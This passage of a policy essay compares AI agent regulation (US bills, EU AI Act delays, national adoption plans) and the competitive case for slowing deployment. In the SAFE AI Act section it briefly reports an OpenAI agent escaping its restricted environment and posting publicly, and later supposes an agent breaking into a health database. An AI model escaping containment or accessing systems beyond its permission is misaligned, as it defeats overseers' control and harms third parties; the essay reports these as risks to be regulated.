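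The government also tests some models before release, again by agreement. In May it announced arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (CGTN, 2026). A later voluntary framework lets developers submit advanced models up to 30 days before public release (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). These tests could find dangerous abilities that a developer missed, but developers can decline to take part.

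### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals would replace these voluntary arrangements with legal duties, but none is law as of early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues describe a common structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would arrange evaluations of advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) summarises the original version, which required risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by the developer's size. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version relies on independent verification organisations to evaluate models and sets no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, developers would find it hard to know what results were good enough,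 though the regulator could adapt more easily as models changed.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent organisations, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Missing evidence would therefore delay a release automatically, whereas a government that only has the power to block releases must intervene to stop one.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. The three announced its outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight, which could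 rule out fully automated AI research.

Under the SAFE draft, evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before public release. OpenAI's long-running agent escaped its restricted environment and posted on a public website during a limited internal release, so a test required only before public release would have come too late. The draft might still miss failures that happen during training, before a developer has deployed the model.

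The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This could correct a developer's incentive to release too early. In the earlier example, a developer that bore only part of the damage stood to gain by releasing any agent more than 50% likely to be good. If it had to pay for all the damage, its threshold would rise to 90%, the same as society's. Liability works only if victims can trace the harm to the model and the developer can afford to pay.

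The draft's biggest weakness is how late most of its measures would start. Hashim and colleagues note that emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. A developer that released a new model every four months would release four in that time.

All three bills regulate the model and its developer. A retailer would learn from approval that a model had passed certain safety tests, but not whether a refund agent built on it would pay the right customers or save any money.

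### Which rules require proof of benefit

None of these regimes requires measured proof of benefit before wide deployment. M-25-21 comes closest, because an agency must state the expected benefit and compare it with the existing process. Australia requires agencies to measure how often an agent completes its tasks, which is evidence of capability but not of benefit. The others focus on managing risk. None of the regimes requires a randomised trial or any other study with a comparison group of the kind the UK's Magenta Book guidance recommends.

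| Regime | Applies to | Who checks | Benefit or risk | If evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | High-impact AI in US federal agencies | A reviewer inside the agency | Risk and expected benefit | The agency must stop, unless it has a waiver or is running a pilot |
| Australian addendum | Agents in government agencies | The agency | Risk and task success | No penalty in the evaluation requirements |
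| Singapore's framework | Any organisation deploying agents (voluntary) | The organisation | Risk | No penalty |
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems, mostly from December 2027 | Usually the provider | Risk | Withdrawal and fines |
| White House Accord | Six frontier developers (voluntary) | An auditor the company hires | Risk | No legal penalty |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frontier developers | Independent organisations | Risk | The government could block the model |
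| MONITOR Act (bill) | Advanced models | Independent organisations | Risk | No approval, so no release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models, including internal use | Government evaluators | Risk | The government could block the model |

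## Does slowing adoption make a firm or a country less competitive?

A government that asks for evidence before wide deployment will face the objection that it is giving competitors an advantage. The objection takes three forms: a firm may lose customers to rivals that automate sooner, a country may lose growth or power to another country, and an AI developer that waits may lose to one that doesn't. The objection is weakest for a shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds and strongest for a developer whose rivals are only a few months behind.

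### Firms that automate late

A firm whose agent does a job more cheaply than people can lower its prices, and may then take customers from rivals that still pay people to do the job. The early firm also learns things that a later one can't buy, such as which requests the agent handles badly. A firm that waits for evidence may lose customers before it adopts an agent.

Business leaders expressed this view when the US government published its AI plan in July 2025. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collects their statements. In it, Aaron Levie of the software company Box praises the aim to "accelerate the development and use of AI by removing roadblocks". Box sells AI tools to businesses, so it gains from faster adoption whether or not its customers do.

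How much a firm risks by delaying adoption depends on how much of its cost the agent affects. The retailer's refund agent saves $310,000 a year on 100,000 requests. If one order in ten leads to a request and the average order is $50, the retailer sells $50 million of goods a year. A rival with the same agent could cut its prices by only about 0.6%, which few customers would notice.

A company that answers calls for other firms is in a different position. Suppose wages make up 70% of its costs and agents could do half of the work for a tenth of the price. A rival that used them could cut its costs by nearly a third, and the company might lose most of its contracts if it waited a year.

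There is little evidence on whether early adopters of agents have gained customers or profit. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) draws on interviews with executives at four companies that Fortune magazine ranked among the most advanced users of agents. Salesforce, which also sells agents, began with hundreds inside the company and cut back to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits. "We chased too much all at once," said Andy White, who oversees the company's internal use of agents. Kyndryl, a technology services company, spent its first year counting its agents and then decided that it learned very little from the count.

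The mining company Freeport-McMoRan started with a narrower plan, choosing about ten areas where the work was frequent, laborious and data-heavy. For six months, its agents have processed invoices for one product line, worth about $500 million in total. Prices vary with the by-products in each load. The company reports significant cost savings and plans to add other products.

Of the four companies, the one that chose its uses most carefully reports a clear saving, while the two that began by using as many agents as possible had to change their approach. Four companies are too few to prove anything about timing, and cost savings aren't the same as market share or profit. A firm that gave up on agents also wouldn't appear in a ranking of heavy users.

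Some firms have returned to using people for work they had given to AI. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service staff. In May 2025 its chief executive said the emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring people for customer service again, though it kept the assistant. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts after it introduced a voice bot. In August 2025, after the staff union reported that calls were rising, the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised.

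Neither case shows that firms lose customers by adopting early. Both firms could hire or keep enough people to recover, which might be harder after several years. The cases are evidence that a slower rival can sometimes catch up, since the early firm may lose some of its lead while fixing its mistakes.

Most firms in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported no effect of AI on productivity. If agents had already moved many customers between firms, some effect should have appeared, so a large shift is unlikely so far, though better agents could change that. A firm that waits can also buy a cheaper and probably better agent, and can ask its rivals' former customers what went wrong.

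### Adoption as a national strategy

*America's AI Action Plan*, which those executives were praising, describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. The Trump administration argues in it that growth and new jobs ultimately come from using technology, so the country must lead in applying AI as well as building it. The administration also wants other countries to adopt American AI systems and standards. If they do, the early leader will keep customers abroad and influence over the rules long after rivals have caught up technically.

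The *2025 AI Action Plan* (archived by AGORA, 2025) identifies slow adoption as the bottleneck, particularly in large, established organisations. The administration's remedy is a "try-first" culture across American industry. Federal agencies are to find and remove rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and agencies that fund AI are to consider whether a state's AI laws would make that funding less effective.

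China's cabinet, the State Council, has set targets for the adoption of agents and a new generation of smart devices. The targets in its *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), usually called "AI Plus", are penetration rates of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The State Council wants these technologies used in industries from software and finance to transport and trade, and in jobs with labour shortages or dangerous conditions.

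USSC's *Intelligent everything*, an Australian analysis of the plan, points out that China has given no guidance on how to measure penetration. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could reach 70% even if no factory used agents for substantive work. An American official who compared that figure with the 40% of large organisations that were scaling agents in McKinsey's survey would conclude that the United States was far behind, though the two figures may measure different things.

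Both governments also ask for some of the evidence that people who raise this objection consider a burden. Under the American plan, firms could deploy and test AI tools quickly in regulatory sandboxes (settings where a regulator relaxes or adapts its rules), but would have to commit to sharing data and results openly. Federal agencies would also measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks. AI Plus includes national bases for pilot projects and arrangements to tolerate failed experiments. The State Council asks for "safe, steady, and orderly" use in government services.

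In May 2026 three Chinese agencies issued guidelines specifically for AI agents. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the guidelines name 19 typical uses to promote and list safety and controllability among their basic principles. A staged rollout with a comparison group would fit either country's plan quite well, but a rule that kept agents out of most workplaces until someone had proved their benefit would not.

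### Ding's argument about diffusion

The best scholarly support for national adoption plans comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the balance of power shifts towards the country that most widely spreads a general-purpose technology, one that nearly every part of an economy can use, such as electricity. He argues that this can happen even if another country invents the technology or dominates the newest industry. He said in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that technologies "only make their mark when they diffuse to a population of potential users".

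Ding's main historical example is the late nineteenth century. Germany led in new science-based industries such as chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. He attributes this largely to machine tools and the methods that went with them, which spread through many American industries because the country trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers.

Ding's argument is a good reason not to judge the AI race by whose laboratory has the best model. It also implies that a country would lose a lot by delaying the use of agents in general, because most of the benefit comes from ordinary firms. But it gives less reason to hurry any one deployment. Machine tools took decades to spread, so a six-month trial would have made little difference. Ding also emphasises skills and institutions, so a country could follow his advice by training more people to set up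 and check agents, without relaxing any safety rule.

Widespread adoption of a technology helps a country only if it works for the firms that adopt it. Suppose two countries each have 100,000 firms. In the first, 70% quickly adopt an agent, but it raises output in only a third of them, so about 23,000 firms benefit. In the second, trials screen out most of the useless agents, and only 40% of firms adopt one, but three-quarters of those benefit, or 30,000 firms. With different figures, more firms would benefit in the faster country, but a target based only on the adoption rate doesn't measure how many firms benefit.

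According to The Wire China's introduction to an interview with Ding, he believes the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. If he is right, the United States has less reason to fear a pause for testing than talk of a race suggests. But his book came out the year before AI Plus, China's plan to correct this weakness, and it is too soon to know whether the plan is working.

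Faster approval wouldn't remove some of the obstacles to using AI in manufacturing. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) quotes Yang Chao, a researcher at a Chinese State Council institute, who thinks the main problems are strict data and reliability requirements, varied production settings and cost, rather than the limits of large AI models. A national adoption target doesn't give a factory manager the evidence needed to judge whether an agent is reliable enough for a production line.

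### Whether rivals will refuse to slow down

A rival country may also regulate AI, though the argument that slowing adoption makes a country less competitive usually assumes the rival will press ahead whatever happens. China has no national law devoted to AI yet, but on 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official of its economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on a basic, comprehensive one. He also promised safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

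Officials had made similar promises before. The justice minister spoke of faster work on AI legislation at this year's parliamentary meetings, and the planning agency promised in July to speed up an AI law, as the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reported. At the November press conference, officials also said they would deepen AI Plus up to 2030.

The Chinese government expects to regulate AI and promote it at the same time. This is evidence against the claim that a rival will never accept rules, but it doesn't show that China will slow down. A law could require strong evidence before wide deployment, or it could mostly settle who owns data and who pays for computing power. The draft's rules on what a company must show before deploying an agent will be much more informative than the promises.

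Even if a rival doesn't slow down, a delay may cost less than talk of a race suggests. Suppose agents would raise a country's output by 0.75%, building up evenly over three years, and every deployment happens a year late. For three years, output is 0.25% lower than it would have been, and then the country catches up. The total loss is 0.75% of one year's output, or $225 billion for an economy of $30 trillion. That is far too much to give up for paperwork, but it is a one-off loss.

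The gap would be permanent, or even grow, if early use made later progress faster. That is a serious possibility for agents that do AI research, because a lead in research could help produce the next one. Refund agents seem unlikely to have that effect.

### What developers' safety policies say about rivals

A developer that delays a dangerous model can't stop another developer from releasing one. If a less careful developer does, the public would have the same dangerous technology, built with less care. If the careful company falls behind, it loses revenue and researchers, and may lose its influence over how the industry behaves.

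In its safety policy, Anthropic argues that slowing down makes a firm less competitive. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

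The change was a little smaller than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by one insider, points out that earlier versions of the policy already let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still listed as the current version on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026), separates measures the company plans to carry out whatever its rivals do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the stricter recommendations alone, but promises to stay in line with them when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too. It fears a situation in which careful developers stop and careless ones set the pace, but concedes that this "has not yet arisen".

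The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

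These clauses make much more sense for dangers that come from a model's users than for an agent's own misbehaviour. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second company prevents less harm by withholding the same help. But when one developer's agent breaks into a health database, another developer's equally careless agent is no safer to release, because it may break into databases too.

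Both clauses also let a company relax its standards in response to other companies' conduct, so one careless developer could lead several careful ones to lower theirs. OpenAI's conditions limit that risk, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic voluntarily slowed down, which tests the fear that a firm that does so will fall behind. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects. It wanted time to improve the security of its model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and the quality of its alignment.

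A six-week delay in training a new model is a real concession in this industry. *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's view that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart. It adds that he may extend the delay if the safety work isn't ready in January.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. The rise counts against the view that waiting does a developer too much harm, but one day's share price is weak evidence. The shares had been on the market for less than two weeks, and investors may have expected the delay to be too short to matter. OpenAI's leaders also called for shared safety standards on the same day, which could have persuaded investors that Anthropic wouldn't be slowing down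 alone.

Press reports differ on what Anthropic paused. Rojas describes a delay to training that does not affect current products, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. In either case, customers can keep using the agents they have, so the episode concerns the disadvantages of slower development and provides no evidence about those of slower adoption.

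Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he argues that competition can also raise standards. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Amodei has an obvious interest in this account and gives no figures, though the mechanism is plausible where companies compete hard for few researchers.

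### A race between two retailers

An example with two firms shows the logic of the objection. Suppose retailers A and B each make a profit of $6 million a year. Either can deploy an agent now or wait a year for better tests. A retailer that deploys alone takes customers worth $5 million from the other. Deploying now also causes $3 million in losses from failures that another year of testing would have prevented. If both deploy now, no customers move, but both pay for the failures. The table shows profits in millions of dollars.

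| | B waits | B deploys now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 6, B 6 | A 1, B 8 |
| **A deploys now** | A 8, B 1 | A 3, B 3 |

If B waits, A makes $8 million by deploying and $6 million by waiting. If B deploys, A makes $3 million by deploying and $1 million by waiting. A should therefore deploy either way, and B should reason the same way. Each ends up with $3 million, although each would have made $6 million if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when the managers are neither reckless nor mistaken about the agent.

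Now suppose early failures cost $6 million, and imitation is so quick and cheap that a retailer deploying alone wins customers worth only $2 million before the other retailer copies it.

| | B waits | B deploys now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 6, B 6 | A 4, B 2 |
| **A deploys now** | A 2, B 4 | A 0, B 0 |

If B waits, A makes 6 by waiting and 2 by deploying. If B deploys, A makes 4 by waiting and nothing by deploying. Both retailers therefore wait, even without an agreement, a regulator or trust in each other. Whatever the figures, a retailer in this example should deploy early only if the customers it would win are worth more than the failures it would pay for.

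Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi subsidiary, lost far more from one crash and its handling of it than it would have from a few months of slower growth. The company was expanding quickly when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. California suspended its permits within weeks, partly because regulators believed it had withheld information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, while its competitor Waymo kept expanding.

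It matters a great deal who pays for an agent's failures. Suppose that in the second example customers bear $5 million of each retailer's $6 million in failures. A retailer that deploys alone now makes $7 million instead of $6 million. If both deploy, they make $5 million each, while one that waits as the other deploys makes only $4 million. Each retailer now earns more by deploying, whatever the other does, so the race returns even though the agent is as dangerous as before. Making firms pay for the harm their agents do can therefore end a race without any rule about when to deploy.

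The retailers in the first example can also both keep waiting if they face the same choice every year and each waits only as long as the other does. A retailer that adopted first would gain $2 million in the first year, then lose $3 million in every later year once its rival had followed. It would be better off adopting first only if it valued a dollar next year at less than 40 cents today.

Similar reasoning underlies Anthropic's promise to follow stricter standards if its rivals do. The promise works only if each company can see what the others are doing. Any customer can see a shop's refund agent, but a developer can train a model, or use one internally, for months before outsiders know. Shared restraint is also harder to maintain among ten developers than between two, because any of the ten could end it.

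### Europe's postponement of its high-risk rules

The European Union has delayed parts of its AI Act, partly to help its companies compete. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, moved the start of the Act's duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products that have their own safety laws, from August 2027 to August 2028.

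The competitiveness case is partly practical. The technical standards on how to comply were late, so companies would have had to guess, or pay lawyers to guess, what regulators wanted. In July 2025, more than 40 large European companies asked for a two-year pause. That September, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential report on Europe's economic weakness, called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood.

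The practical part is convincing, because a test that nobody has defined produces poor evidence, and a company that builds its own version may have to repeat the work. Draghi's argument is weaker because it places the whole burden of proof on the rules. Nobody can observe the drawbacks of duties that never take effect, or all the benefits of an agent that is never deployed. Starting with large providers or a single sector would have produced some evidence on both sides.

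Critics mainly object that people lose protection during the postponement. More than 100 civil society groups opposed the wider package of changes to European digital law as an attack on fundamental rights. Suppose a recruitment agent screens 50,000 applicants a month and wrongly rejects 2% more of them than human recruiters would. Over 16 months, it would wrongly reject 16,000 more people. Laws against discrimination still apply, but a rejected applicant would have to suspect the agent before using them. The Act would require the agent's provider to test for the problem before anyone complained.

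The delay also penalises companies that prepared on time, because they have paid for tests and documents that their competitors can put off. An uncertain rule therefore puts the firms that obey it at a competitive disadvantage, and they may conclude that it is safer to ignore the next deadline.

Estimates of the cost of compliance vary with what they include. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000. Checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs come to between 5% and 9% of the system's price, excluding the €5,000 to €8,000 a year that a user might spend on human oversight.

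A study for the Commission found that a company without a quality management system (a documented set of procedures for how it develops and checks its products) would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up and about €71,000 a year running it. For a company that sold 100 systems, the set-up cost would be about €2,000 to €3,300 per system. A start-up that sold only one would spend more on set-up than it earned from the sale. The requirement can therefore lead small providers to leave the market while adding little to a large provider's costs.

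These figures are all forecasts from 2021, before today's agents existed. They make a stronger case for helping small companies, such as through shared tests or simpler paperwork, than for a delay for everyone. They are also barely relevant to most firms that want to use an agent. For example, the retailer's refund agent generally isn't high-risk under the Act, so the postponement saves the retailer almost nothing.

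### Trust, common rules and research

Supporters of evidence-first rollout often reply that trust speeds adoption, so time spent on tests isn't wasted. The Trump administration partly agrees. Its plan attributes slow adoption in critical sectors such as healthcare to distrust or poor understanding of AI, complex regulation, and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk. A government that wants faster adoption has no reason to invent problems with trust, understanding or standards, so its account is some evidence that those problems are real.

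A safety rule doesn't necessarily increase trust. Complex regulation can also discourage adoption, and a hospital manager may be put off as much by a 200-page form as by a lack of evidence. People also adopt tools they don't much trust if the tools are convenient enough. The argument that safety rules help adoption by building trust is most persuasive when the evidence is public and covers something buyers want to know, such as how often the agent gives the wrong dose. Nobody has measured how much faster hospitals or factories adopt an agent after an independent trial than after a sales presentation.

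Common rules offer a more direct answer. In the first two-player example, a law that made both retailers wait would raise their profits from $3 million to $6 million each, without either having to trust the other. A private agreement to wait might break competition law, and it could hurt customers if the agent would have lowered prices. In the second example, both retailers would wait anyway, so the law would only add paperwork costs. A government needs to know which situation it faces before it sets a common rule.

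Developers worried about their rivals have asked for common rules. Amodei proposes US legislation with risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside AI companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. 爱范儿 reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to set safety standards together. In its policy, Anthropic asks countries to harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid "a race to the bottom".

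A country can apply a common rule to every company that sells there, including foreign ones. The EU's duties, for example, cover an American AI recruitment agent sold in France as well as a French one. But the rule doesn't apply abroad unless other countries adopt it, so European companies that use agents still compete there with companies that don't face the same duties. A developer can also move some of its research to another country. The disadvantage is therefore small for a shop that serves local customers, larger for an exporter, and largest for a developer with a global market.

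Slowing one use of AI also needn't slow research. If a government requires a trial before agents can renew prescriptions, scientists can still use agents to look for new drugs, and developers can still train better models. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and development before a product goes on the market. Development can also slow without slowing use, as when Anthropic delayed its next model while customers kept the current ones.

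Adoption and development aren't completely separate, because sales pay for research and use reveals faults. If a trial requirement delayed 2% of a developer's sales for a year, the developer would lose at most 2% of that year's revenue, which is unlikely to decide a race, though a rule that delayed half of its sales might. Slowing the use of AI in AI research does slow that research, and Amodei's limits on self-improving systems would do this deliberately. Those limits need agreement between countries far more than a rule about refund agents does.
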